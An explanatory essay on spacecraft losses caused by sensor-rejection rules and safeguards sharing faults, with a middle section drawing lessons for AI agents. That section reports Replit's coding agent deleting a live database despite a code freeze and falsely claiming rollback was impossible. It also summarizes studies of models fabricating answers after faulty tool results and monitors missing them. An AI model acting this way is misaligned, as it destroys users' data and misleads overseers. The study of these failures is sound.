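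The board believed that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, Schiaparelli would probably have landed successfully, and nobody would then have found the other root causes. ESA's director general, Jan Woerner, made the same point. The next mission would have used the same flawed check between radar and IMU, with a successful landing as evidence that the check worked.

The investigators found one bug. The specification did not fully define how the software should treat the direction of rotation during saturation, so the software used the wrong sign. Tests after the flight showed that this made no difference, so an investigator who stopped at the bug would have blamed the wrong thing. A large error in either direction would have had the same effect, since the cosine of −165 degrees equals that of 165 degrees. Otherwise, the software did what its designers had specified.

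### Could Schiaparelli still have landed?

The board recommended several checks that would have needed no new instruments:

- The attitude must be plausible, for example when the radar is receiving echoes from the ground.
- The altitude cannot be negative.
- The altitude cannot change from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second.
- The vertical acceleration during the final descent cannot be greater than gravity.
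- The altitude and acceleration should roughly match the timeline predicted before the flight.

The second check only compares the computed altitude with zero. The altitude would have failed this check by the time the software began using the radar, three seconds before the parachute separated. Comparing the altitude with the planned timeline would also have revealed a problem, because the computed altitude was below ground more than a minute before the planned landing.

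But Schiaparelli's existing check had detected a problem, which did not help because the software had no other way to land. The board therefore recommended backup modes as well. It believed that Schiaparelli might have landed even after mishandling the saturation if it had used the radar to determine which way was down.

Work by Aboudan and colleagues supports part of this view. The radar had a central beam and three others angled 20 degrees away from it. Over flat ground, the four distances are enough to calculate the lander's tilt. After the crash, the researchers applied this method to the two usable sets of ranges in the telemetry. They found a tilt of about 20 degrees at 14:46:28 and about 5 degrees at 14:46:38, eight seconds before the software accepted the negative altitude. The lander therefore had the data needed to correct most of its attitude error.

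The method does not measure the lander's rotation about the vertical, and it depends on fairly flat ground, which Schiaparelli had below it. It also does not prove that the rest of the landing would have worked, since the lander never demonstrated its final powered descent. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Mission Lesson Learnt* (Martella, 2017) described work at Thales Alenia Space on a similar idea for the next mission, in which the lander would discard its attitude estimate after a long saturation and establish a new one by other means. The board also suggested that the next lander could ignore its IMU while the parachute opened.

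### When a value carries no information

A saturated reading still shows that the real rate is at or above the sensor's limit. Once Schiaparelli's rotation had slowed, the maximum rate no longer gave any information about the motion, but the software kept using it as a measurement. AI agents can likewise treat a value that carries no information as a measurement when a tool returns an empty list, half a table or a garbled number.

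On Schiaparelli, a flag first marked the rotation rate as unreliable, and the software substituted a number for it. Later programs then received an attitude computed from that number, with nothing to distinguish it from a good estimate. Whether a bad value arrives with a warning also matters a great deal for an AI agent.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been using the agent to build an app and had declared a freeze on all changes.

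SaaStr wrote that the agent "panicked" after its database queries came back empty and then ran destructive commands. If so, the case fits the pattern well. An empty result can mean that the database has no records, the query was wrong, or the agent was looking in the wrong place. The agent could not tell which from the result alone, so the result did not justify a drastic repair.

However, the story about panic rests partly on the agent's own statements. When Lemkin questioned it after the deletion, it said, among other things, that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. A language model can produce a plausible reason for an earlier action even if that reason had nothing to do with it. The agent also wrongly claimed that Lemkin could not restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier version. Lemkin did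 recover the data, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. SaaStr later explained that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so it may have had no information about rollback when it made the claim.

Other parts of the account do not depend on the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, the live records that an app's users rely on. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production at the time, so a command issued during development could destroy live records. The freeze existed only as written instructions, which SaaStr says it repeated eleven times in capital letters. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, which protects live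 data regardless of why the agent ran the commands.

### What agents do with faulty tool results

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of motive, because the researchers know what the tool returned. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked a model for facts it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and made sure the tool never returned a usable answer. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the result could not support, or if it declined to answer and gave a false reason. The Replit agent's claim about rollback was a similar error, since it cited a limit that did not exist.

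The main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, with a prompt that told it to base its answers on the tool's output. Overall, 14.1% of its responses were dishonest, but the rate depended heavily on the type of failure:

| What the tool returned | Status shown | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" instead of the value | OK | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
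| Outdated or unavailable data | OK | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| An empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0% |

When the tool returned an error, the model always disclosed it. Nearly all the problems came from results labelled "OK", which resemble the attitude estimate that Schiaparelli's software passed on without warning. The model handled flagged failures better than the lander's software, which went wrong despite having a saturation flag.

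The highest figures should be read with some caution because Sethi and colleagues counted a response as a fabrication even if it only repeated the unusable text, such as giving "#Zx!!" as the account balance. Most users would notice that such an answer was wrong, but an invented balance of $4,182.30 could easily mislead them.

An incomplete result can be harder to notice than a corrupted one. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced faults. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the share that ended in a confident wrong answer ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Partial data led to fabrication most often, in 38.3% of the runs with that fault. In one, an agent received only half the rows, added them up, and reported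 total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750.

The low rate for cut-off responses in the table above comes from a different test, so it need not conflict with this result. Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, so the model could detect that the value was missing, whereas Kaynar and colleagues left the agents with plausible rows from which they could calculate an answer. The 38.3% may be too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, it did not change the tool's output.

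Kaynar and colleagues also tested whether the content of the tool's result caused the fabrication, changing only that content and keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. In the study by Sethi and colleagues, an explicit refusal brought the rate to zero. The agents usually accepted faulty data immediately, which Kaynar and colleagues call "silent ingestion". In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once. Neither study tested the strongest models available in 2026, but DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the four agents, still fabricated answers in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

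### Giving an agent another option

Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses in their test from 14.1% to 0.87% by adding a short instruction. It required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and to choose the second whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Instructions to check the result that did not name a failure state lowered the rate only to 4.5% or 6.5%.

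The researchers' explanation is that the other prompts gave the model no approved alternative to answering. Schiaparelli's software was in a similar position when its check failed, because it had no backup mode and had to use the radar. But the benchmark contained only unusable results, so these figures do not measure how often the instruction would lead a model to reject good data.

Prompts help less when the agent has not noticed a problem. When Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent values, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data it stayed about the same, going from 38% to 40%. Written reasoning helped somewhat, since removing it raised the overall rate to 25.6%.

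The researchers then added a monitor that combined a second, stronger model with ordinary code that compared the agent's final answer with its tool results. This reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with partial data. The monitor's step-by-step supervision began only after a visible error, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. The code could not catch the mistake either, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received. Detecting it requires a fact from outside those rows, such as how many rows the table should contain, just as the board's altitude check relies on the fact that a descending lander cannot be underground.

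## Safeguards that contributed to the loss: Hakuto-R, DART and Hitomi

Schiaparelli's radar check detected a real contradiction but could not prevent the crash. On three other missions, safeguards failed in worse ways. The Japanese company ispace lost a Moon lander in 2023 because a rule meant to exclude faulty sensors excluded a working one. In 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft hit the satellite it was approaching, despite carrying collision-avoidance software. Hitomi, an X-ray observatory of the Japanese space agency JAXA, broke up in 2016 after it entered safe mode and its thrusters spun it faster.

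### Hakuto-R and the crater rim

ispace's first lander flew on a mission called Hakuto-R Mission 1. On 26 April 2023, Japan time, it began its descent from about 100 km above the Moon. An hour later it was upright and descending at less than 1 m/s, just as its designers had planned for the moment of landing, and its software put its altitude at zero. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), it was actually about 5 km above the surface.

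Hakuto-R's software calculated altitude from the IMU and corrected the result with a laser rangefinder, which measures the distance to the ground. SpaceNews reported that the two matched until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, its planned landing site. The ground dropped by about 3 km at the rim, and the rangefinder's reading rose by the same amount. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on.

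The lander continued down at about 1 m/s. At that speed, the last 5 km would have taken 83 minutes, and the fuel ran out long before then. Lunar gravity is 1.62 m/s², so a fall from 5 km ends at about

$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 1.62 \times 5{,}000} \approx 127 \text{ m/s}$$

which fits the impact speed of more than 100 m/s that ispace gave.

The crater rim accounts for only about 3 km of the 5 km error. ispace did not explain the rest in its statement. The altitude estimate may have drifted once the rangefinder was no longer correcting it.

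ispace's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, told reporters that the company had chosen the rule deliberately, "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". The engineers had tested it mainly for a different place. The lander was originally going to Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, and ispace changed the site after completing the main design review in February 2021. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, dates the final choice to just a month before the launch in December 2022. The company's simulations of the new route did not represent the terrain well enough to expose the problem. Draper, an American engineering company, had written the software, but Ujiie accepted the blame for ispace because the fault lay in the requirements it had given Draper.

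### How one rejection leads to the next

Navigation software predicts what a sensor should read and can discard a reading that differs too much from the prediction. Engineers call this editing. For a single sensor, a typical rule rejects a reading if

$$|y - \hat{y}| > k\sqrt{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_s^2}$$

where $y$ is the reading, $\hat{y}$ the predicted reading, $\sigma_p$ the uncertainty that the software assigns to its prediction, and $\sigma_s$ the sensor's normal noise. The designers choose $k$, the number of standard deviations they will tolerate.

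Carpenter and D’Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, NASA's handbook on the subject, give a general form that can test several readings at once:

$$m^2 = r^{T} W^{-1} r$$

Here $r$ is the list of differences between the readings and their predictions, and $W$ describes how large those differences should be and how they vary together. The software rejects the readings if $m^2$ exceeds a limit. The designers take this limit from the chi-squared distribution, which gives the chance that ordinary noise would produce a value that large. With one reading, this is the simpler rule above.

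ispace's statement does not give its threshold, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the software assigns its altitude prediction an uncertainty of 100 m, the rangefinder's noise is 20 m, and $k$ is 3. The limit is then

$$3\sqrt{100^2 + 20^2} \approx 306 \text{ m}$$

| Moment | Rangefinder (correct) | Predicted reading | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rim | 6,000 m | 6,000 m | 0 m | Accept |
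| Just after the rim | 9,000 m | 6,000 m | 3,000 m | Reject |
| 3 km lower | 6,000 m | 3,000 m | 3,000 m | Reject |
| 3 km lower again | 3,000 m | 0 m | 3,000 m | Reject |

As the lander descends, the rangefinder's reading and the predicted altitude fall together, so the difference stays at 3,000 m. Only an accepted reading could correct the prediction, but the software rejects every reading, however accurate, because the prediction is wrong.

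A navigation filter normally increases $\sigma_p$ while it receives no corrections, which widens the limit. In this example, $\sigma_p$ would have to reach about 1,000 m before the software accepted the rangefinder's readings again. If $\sigma_p$ grew by 1 m every second, that would take 15 minutes, which may be longer than a lander has left.

Mehta presumed that ispace's software kept testing the rangefinder and rejecting it. The software might instead have excluded the sensor permanently after the first failure. Either way, correct readings could no longer affect the altitude estimate.

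### Accepting bad data or rejecting good data

It would be easy to conclude that ispace should simply have left the rule out. But suppose the lander had been over flat ground and the rangefinder had wrongly reported an extra 3 km. A standard navigation filter corrects its prediction by a fraction of the difference, called the gain:

$$K = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_s^2} = \frac{100^2}{100^2 + 20^2} \approx 0.96$$

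With the same numbers as before, a single false reading would have moved the altitude estimate by almost 2.9 km. Accepting a false jump is therefore about as harmful as rejecting a real one, and the software cannot tell which is which by size.

Raising the threshold does not solve the problem either, because a rule that accepted a real change of 3 km would also accept any smaller fault, including many that could destroy the lander.

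| | The sensor is right | The sensor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software accepts the reading | The estimate improves | One reading can corrupt the estimate |
| Software rejects the reading | The estimate's error may persist | The estimate is protected |

Editing also helps keep the filter's approximations valid. The extended Kalman filter, which NASA has used since Apollo, treats curved relationships as straight lines over short distances. A very large correction invalidates this approximation even if the sensor is accurate, so Carpenter and D'Souza call editing essential for such filters.

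A reading can also be accurate but late. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* describes how editing may reject such a reading on a fast-moving vehicle, because the vehicle's state has changed since the sensor took it. Repeatedly using late readings is also risky, because the errors can build up until the estimate no longer follows the vehicle.

The readings after a jump are better evidence of whether a sensor has failed than the jump is. A glitch soon disappears, and a stuck sensor keeps reporting the same value as the lander descends. After the crater rim, Hakuto-R's rangefinder should have shown the altitude falling at the rate the IMU indicated. A run of such readings would have been a good reason to doubt the altitude estimate, but not proof that it was wrong, since readings from a rangefinder with a constant 3 km error would have fallen at the same rate.

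A better prediction would have avoided the dilemma. The predicted reading depends on the height of the ground as well as the lander's position. If the software had accounted for the crater, it could have predicted the 3 km jump in the reading.

### DART's collision avoidance

NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) on 15 April 2005 to test approaching another satellite without help from the ground. Its target was MUBLCOM, an old but working communications satellite. DART collided with MUBLCOM about 11 hours into a planned 24-hour mission.

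NASA withheld the board's full report because of export controls, so the public account comes from NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, which describes several errors that reinforced one another. The board's chair, Scott Croomes, told reporters that the failure had no single cause, according to *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft’s Failure, Chief Investigator Says*.

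DART compared its estimated position with GPS measurements. If the two differed too much, its software, unlike Hakuto-R's, discarded the estimate and restarted from the sensor data, including the GPS velocity. But the velocity from DART's main GPS receiver was wrong by about 0.6 m/s. After each reset, the estimate drifted away from the measurements until it triggered another reset, about once every three minutes. An uncorrected error of 0.6 m/s adds up to 108 m in that time. DART repeatedly fired its thrusters in response to the bad estimates and used far more fuel than planned.

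The specification required the software to handle velocity errors of up to 2 m/s, more than three times the actual error, but the design could not. Engineers had also lowered the gain late in development, which made the software rely too heavily on its own estimate. Because of pressure to launch on time, they did not test the change properly. The board showed after the accident that the original gain would have broken the cycle of resets, even with the design weakness.

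The pre-flight simulations did not reveal the fault because they assumed that the GPS receiver measured velocity perfectly. Most of the team did not know that the software used this velocity. Someone had added it to the reset procedure without adequate documentation. The team also never installed a fix for the receiver's known error.

A second sensor, an optical instrument designed to measure both the direction and the distance to MUBLCOM at close range, could have corrected the distance estimate. But the software would switch on the distance measurements only after DART had passed through an imaginary sphere 200 m behind the target, with a radius of 6.3 m. As on Hakuto-R, navigation errors kept the software from using data that could have corrected them. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 m, so it never received accurate distances, although it continued to receive accurate directions,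 which kept it pointed at MUBLCOM.

DART's collision avoidance system activated 1 minute 23 seconds before impact. At the final closing speed of 1.5 m/s, DART would have been about 125 m from MUBLCOM, so it may still have had room to back away. But the collision avoidance software took its position and speed from the same navigation data as the guidance system. At the moment of impact, according to those data, DART was 130 m from MUBLCOM and moving away at 0.3 m/s.

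This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both a component and its safeguard. Suppose navigation fails on one mission in 100 and an independent collision avoidance system also fails one time in 100. The chance that both fail together is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or one in 10,000. If collision avoidance uses the same navigation data, a navigation failure can disable both, and the chance is close to one in 100. For that type of fault, the safeguard adds almost nothing.

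NASA reports that the team had analyzed what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not if it kept working badly. DART's GPS receiver kept producing a velocity that was inaccurate but close enough to look normal. The board recommended that future spacecraft of this kind sense collisions with instruments completely independent of their main navigation sensors.

Controllers had noticed the navigation problem and the high fuel use before the collision, but they could do nothing because DART could not receive commands. Its designers had considered a command link inconsistent with demonstrating autonomy. Both satellites survived, and MUBLCOM was soon working again.

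### Hitomi's false rotation

Hitomi's loss involved a data-rejection rule like Hakuto-R's and a safeguard that, like DART's, relied on the same data as the system it was meant to check. The fallback that should have saved the spacecraft was also faulty.

JAXA launched Hitomi on 17 February 2016. The satellite used gyroscopes to measure how fast it was turning and a star tracker, a camera that recognises star patterns, to measure its orientation. Gyroscopes typically show a very small rotation even when still. Hitomi's software estimated this error, called the bias, by comparing the gyroscopes with the star tracker, and subtracted it from the gyroscope readings.

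JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs what happened on 26 March:

| Time (Japan) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 03:22 | Hitomi finishes turning towards a new target, out of contact with the ground |
| 04:10 | The star tracker starts tracking, then drops out; the false rotation rate remains in the software |
| 04:14 | The star tracker returns, but the software rejects its data |
| 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52 | Ground stations receive signals from Hitomi, which is pointing the wrong way |
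| 10:06 to 10:10 | Hitomi enters its thruster-based safe mode (estimate) |
| About 10:37 | Hitomi breaks up (estimate) |

After each turn, the software restarted its attitude calculation with a high gain so that Hitomi could begin observing quickly. This produced a large error in the estimated bias, which the star tracker normally soon corrected. On 26 March the tracker dropped out before correcting the error, and the software kept a false rotation rate of 21.7 degrees per hour about one axis.

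Hitomi was hardly rotating, but its software calculated that it was turning and used the reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn a satellite when they change speed) to cancel the supposed motion. This set the satellite turning at about 22 degrees per hour, while the software calculated that the satellite was still.

When the star tracker returned, the software compared its attitude with the estimate and rejected the tracker because they differed by more than one degree. The false rate had been in use for about four minutes, enough to build up an error of

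$$21.7 \times \frac{4}{60} \approx 1.4^\circ$$

On Hitomi, the gap between sensor and estimate would have reached the one-degree limit after 2 minutes 46 seconds. The gap on Hakuto-R came from one sudden change, but Hitomi's kept growing, so the star tracker became less likely to pass the test with every minute.

JAXA chose this rule because the star tracker's output was sometimes noisy and the gyroscopes stayed fairly accurate without it for a while. The designers expected ground controllers to deal with any longer disagreement. Hitomi had a second star tracker, but JAXA was using only one that day because it had not finished adjusting them.

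There had been warnings before the dropout. The star trackers had already lost their lock or produced invalid data 19 times since launch. During development, a review committee had also discussed the temporary rise in the estimated bias and decided that the setting did not need to change, though not every member agreed.

### Six hours with the wrong attitude

Hitomi should have entered safe mode when it turned too far from the Sun. It carried a sun sensor that could have detected this, but the fault-detection software instead used the estimated attitude, which showed Hitomi still pointing correctly. At the last contact, shortly before 10:04, the Sun was about 123 degrees from where it should have been, while the normal limit was 30 degrees.

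The designers had left the sun sensor out of the check because its accurate field of view covered only 20 degrees. Hitomi could point up to 30 degrees from the Sun during normal observations, so the sensor might have triggered safe mode unnecessarily, and the project wanted to avoid losing observing time. JAXA later judged that the attitude control system's requirements covered good observing conditions in much more detail than safety.

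The designers had also considered an automatic alarm for when the software had not used a star tracker's data for some time. They left this check to ground staff as well, but did not communicate the procedure properly. Ground stations in Spain and Australia received signals from Hitomi three times that morning. The telemetry showed the wrong attitude, and the power supply was low on two of the passes. But since 17 March, JAXA had used such contacts only to measure the satellite's distance and had not monitored its telemetry.

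Meanwhile, the reaction wheels were accumulating angular momentum. Hitomi normally shed it with electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field, but these need the correct attitude to push the right way. By the last contact, the wheels had reached 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to their limit of 120. They passed the limit soon afterwards, and Hitomi switched to a safe mode that used thrusters.

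### The safe mode that spun the satellite faster

This safe mode was designed to switch to backup equipment, stop any fast rotation, and use the sun sensor to turn the solar panels back towards the Sun. Hitomi would then turn slowly, with enough power to wait for commands. Because the safe mode did not depend on the false attitude estimate, it could have rescued the satellite if the thruster settings had been right.

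Those settings were a table of numbers that the software used to calculate how long to fire each thruster for a given turning force. The table had a separate column for each direction, and every number had to be positive. On Hitomi, the columns for the negative directions contained negative numbers.

JAXA illustrates the effect with simplified numbers. Suppose the software requests a force of 100 units in the negative direction around one axis:

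| Thruster | Firing time with correct settings | Calculated time with Hitomi's settings | Time after fuel-saving step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

A thruster cannot fire for a negative time, but before firing, the software subtracted the lowest of the four thrusters' firing times from all four. This saved fuel by removing any thrust they had in common. With the wrong settings, the lowest time was −100, and subtracting it raised the times for thrusters 1 and 3 from 0 to 100. Firing that pair would turn the satellite in the positive direction.

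A command to turn either way around the axis therefore pushed Hitomi in the positive direction. Once it was rotating that way, each attempt to slow it made it spin faster, which led to another attempt.

JAXA calculated that the satellite's extending arm, the part weakest against rotation about the main axis, would break at about 125 degrees per second, roughly 20,000 times as fast as the rotation that had started the emergency. The arm and both solar panels probably broke off within about half an hour of the switch to thrusters. Nobody received telemetry from this period, so JAXA reconstructed the events using simulations, structural analysis and observations of the debris.

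Hitomi had been carrying the wrong thruster settings for almost four weeks. It needed new settings because extending the arm had changed its mass distribution. On 25 February an operator at a support company calculated them with two software tools. The first tool gave some results as negative numbers, which the operator had to make positive before entering them in the second. The operator had not done this task before and did not know about the conversion. JAXA had no manual for the tools because their developers had built them for their own use.

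A simulation could have caught the mistake. The operator verbally asked a colleague to run one but did not make clear that the new settings needed checking, and nobody checked them. JAXA ordered the upload without noticing that the check had been missed, and an operator sent the settings to Hitomi on 28 February. The error had no effect while the reaction wheels controlled the satellite.

JAXA also said the software might have prevented the whole sequence by using a sun sensor with a wider view. Hitomi would then have entered a different safe mode, which used the reaction wheels and reset the false bias. It would not have needed its thrusters, so the wrong settings would have done no harm that day.

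### The case for safeguards, and how to improve them

Sensors do fail, as when DART's GPS receiver gave a false velocity and Hitomi's star trackers dropped out repeatedly. In *Best Practices for the Design, Development, and Operation*, Dennehy (2023) draws on decades of NASA missions to conclude that no component is completely free from failure, and recommends several overlapping layers of protection because no single layer will work perfectly. The losses described here support using such layers, provided they do not share the same faults.

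A spacecraft should not reject a sensor's readings indefinitely. After Hitomi, JAXA told its other projects that a spacecraft should not spend a long time relying on its own estimate while rejecting a star tracker. Carpenter and D'Souza describe one way to resume using a rejected sensor. If the navigation filter is rejecting readings because its uncertainty is set too low, it can keep its current estimate but increase the uncertainty. In the Hakuto-R example, raising the uncertainty from 100 m to 2,000 m would widen the limit from 306 m to about 6,000 m. The filter would then accept the next correct reading and remove almost all of the 3,000 m error in one step.

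But using a rejected rangefinder again would be dangerous if its readings were wrong. DART readily went back to using its GPS receiver and took in a false velocity each time. The software should therefore check whether a sensor's recent readings agree with one another and with some other source before relying on that sensor again.

People can sometimes make this decision. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) advises giving operators a command that overrides automatic rejection, and suggests three settings for each type of measurement: test it as usual, always reject it, or always accept it. A radio signal takes little more than a second to reach the Moon, so such a command could in principle have reached Hakuto-R in time. The controllers would still have had to work out, before the fuel ran out, that the rangefinder was right.

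A safeguard also needs evidence that does not come from the estimate it is checking. This evidence can be crude. Hitomi's solar panels were producing less power than they should have, a good sign that they were no longer facing the Sun. JAXA now recommends using measured power or a sun sensor to detect a wrong attitude when the star tracker is unavailable. NASA recommends keeping a backup prediction of the spacecraft's path that later measurements cannot alter. The software can compare its current estimate with this backup, or restart from it.

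Two sources may still not be enough to show which one to trust. Hakuto-R's IMU and rangefinder were separate instruments, but their disagreement showed only that something was wrong. A map of the crater could have served as a third source.

Finally, engineers have to test the fallback in the state in which the spacecraft will use it. Hitomi's safe mode had worked in simulations before launch, but with different thruster settings. JAXA's new rule is to use settings verified before launch wherever possible, and to run any others through a simulator before sending them. Tests should also include slightly inaccurate sensors. DART's simulations used a perfect GPS receiver, so they could not show how its software would handle a biased one. Dennehy notes that engineers cannot fully reproduce spaceflight on the ground and depend heavily on simulations, so they need to check the simulations independently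 too.

### ispace's second landing

ispace tried again on 6 June 2025 with a lander called Resilience. It crashed too, and once again the lander had lacked usable altitude data. This time the fault was in the rangefinder itself.

According to ispace (2025), the rangefinder started giving valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down. It produced no altitude until Resilience was less than half a mile (800 m) above the surface, reported Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* gives the last telemetry as 193 m above the ground at 42 m/s. If the lander was moving straight down, it was less than five seconds from impact. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of

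$$\frac{42^2}{2 \times 193} \approx 4.6 \text{ m/s}^2$$

as well as enough thrust to support the lander's weight.

ispace ruled out the guidance software and found no sign that the rangefinder had been pointing the wrong way. It thought it likely that the instrument had deteriorated during the flight or had never performed as well as expected. Company officials said that the software changes made after the first crash had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025). They had not yet identified the exact hardware fault, however, and planned to bring in outside experts.

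So ispace appears to have fixed the first problem, but the fix did not protect against the second. The first lander's rejection rule was meant for hardware failures, and Resilience later had a hardware failure. Even a perfect rejection rule only removes bad readings, so it cannot supply the altitude that a failed rangefinder should have measured.

jatan.space reported that the second lander, Resilience, carried a different rangefinder model because the manufacturer had stopped making the earlier one. The original had measured the crater correctly on the first flight in 2023, but that did not show how its replacement would perform.

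An investigation that asked only why the software rejected the rangefinder's readings would have led to a better rule for rejecting them. One that also asked what would happen if the rangefinder gave no useful data might have led to a second source of altitude data, which could have helped on both flights. After the second crash, ispace said it would reconsider its landing sensors and expand its tests, at a cost of up to 1.5 billion yen across its next two missions.

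### When there is time to stop

Hakuto-R could not safely wait for someone to resolve the conflict in its sensor data. Descending even more slowly would only have made it run out of fuel at a greater height. A lander needs a rule for acting on conflicting data, and sometimes that rule will lead it to use the wrong source.

A satellite in orbit usually has more time to respond than a lander. Hitomi turned slowly in the wrong direction for almost six hours before it switched to its thrusters. It could have stopped observing once the star tracker and the estimate of its orientation had disagreed for more than a few minutes, though it would have lost some observing time. DART could have moved away from MUBLCOM and waited, but only if its software had measured the distance correctly or its controllers had been able to send it a command.

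Most AI agents are more like satellites than landers because they can stop and wait for instructions. A coding agent that finds conflicting accounts of which database is live can leave both databases alone and ask. Its designers therefore do not have to choose in advance which source it should accept, as ispace's designers did. They can have the agent stop before any action that would be hard to undo if its sources seriously conflict.

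Stopping can be disruptive or unsafe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished, and an agent can stop only if its designers have given it a way to. Designers may also be tempted to reduce the number of interruptions, much as Hitomi's designers did to protect observing time. A pause also achieves little if nobody looks at the reason for it, as with the telemetry that Hitomi sent down three times that morning.

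An agent's safeguards can also share its mistakes. The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues tested could not detect a wrong total when it checked the total against the same incomplete rows the agent had used. A monitor that relies on the agent's written reasoning has a similar weakness, because the reasoning may describe a situation that does not exist. Before an agent deletes what it describes as a test database, a separate program could check directly whether it is one. Operators who are counting on a backup in case that check fails should try restoring one beforehand.

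## Software that correctly followed a wrong specification

Hitomi's software applied its thruster table correctly, but the table was wrong. Other missions have failed in a similar way, and the repair depends on where the fault lay. If the code departs from its specification, a programmer has to correct the code. But code that follows its specification perfectly can still destroy the spacecraft if the specification is wrong for the situation. A specification can also omit something that matters, leaving programmers to guess or to miss that there is a decision to make. Mars Polar Lander's programmers had this kind of gap because a requirement never reached them.

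### A function left over from Ariane 4

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. ESA and the French space agency CNES set up the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, which published its findings six weeks later in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the source for this account.

The rocket got its attitude from an inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The unit's design and software were almost the same as on the older Ariane 4. One part of the software aligned the system before launch by working out which way was down and which was north. This works only while the rocket stands still. After lift-off, the function treated the rocket's movement as sensor error, so its results were meaningless.

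On Ariane 5, the alignment software kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a feature inherited from Ariane 4. Repeating the full alignment took 45 minutes or more, so if controllers had to stop the countdown in its last few seconds, they could miss a short launch window. Ariane 4's designers therefore let the alignment continue for 50 seconds, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

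### Why 16 bits were too few

The alignment function calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software first held it as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with room for enormous values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits have 65,536 possible combinations, so the integer $n$ has to lie in the range

$$-2^{15} = -32{,}768 \;\le\; n \;\le\; 2^{15} - 1 = 32{,}767$$

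The board's report does not include the value that overflowed, so these numbers are only illustrative. If the horizontal bias grew by 200 units a second on Ariane 4, it would grow by 1,000 units a second on Ariane 5, which built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

| Time after lift-off | Ariane 4 | Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 s | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 30 s | 6,000 | 30,000 |
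| 33 s | 6,600 | 33,000 (too large) |
| 40 s | 8,000 | Not reached |

On Ariane 4, the value would have reached about a quarter of the limit by the time the function stopped, but on Ariane 5 it would have passed the limit after 32.8 seconds. The actual overflow came about 30 seconds after lift-off, roughly ten seconds before the function was due to stop.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that might not fit when converted, but protected only four because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity. They had reasoned that the other three, including the horizontal bias, were either physically limited or well below the limit. For the horizontal bias, this was true on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three variables against a trajectory, and the project's partners had agreed to leave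 Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

A protected conversion could have stored 32,767 whenever the true value was larger. On Ariane 5 this would probably have done no harm, because nothing in flight needed the alignment result, but a similar substitution in Schiaparelli's software had disastrous results.

### Two working computers shut down

The rocket could have survived the overflow. The overflow raised an exception, an error that interrupts a program's normal running, and the specification required the software to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, saving the details in memory, and shutting down the processor. That response makes sense if a component has failed at random, because an identical unit can take over.

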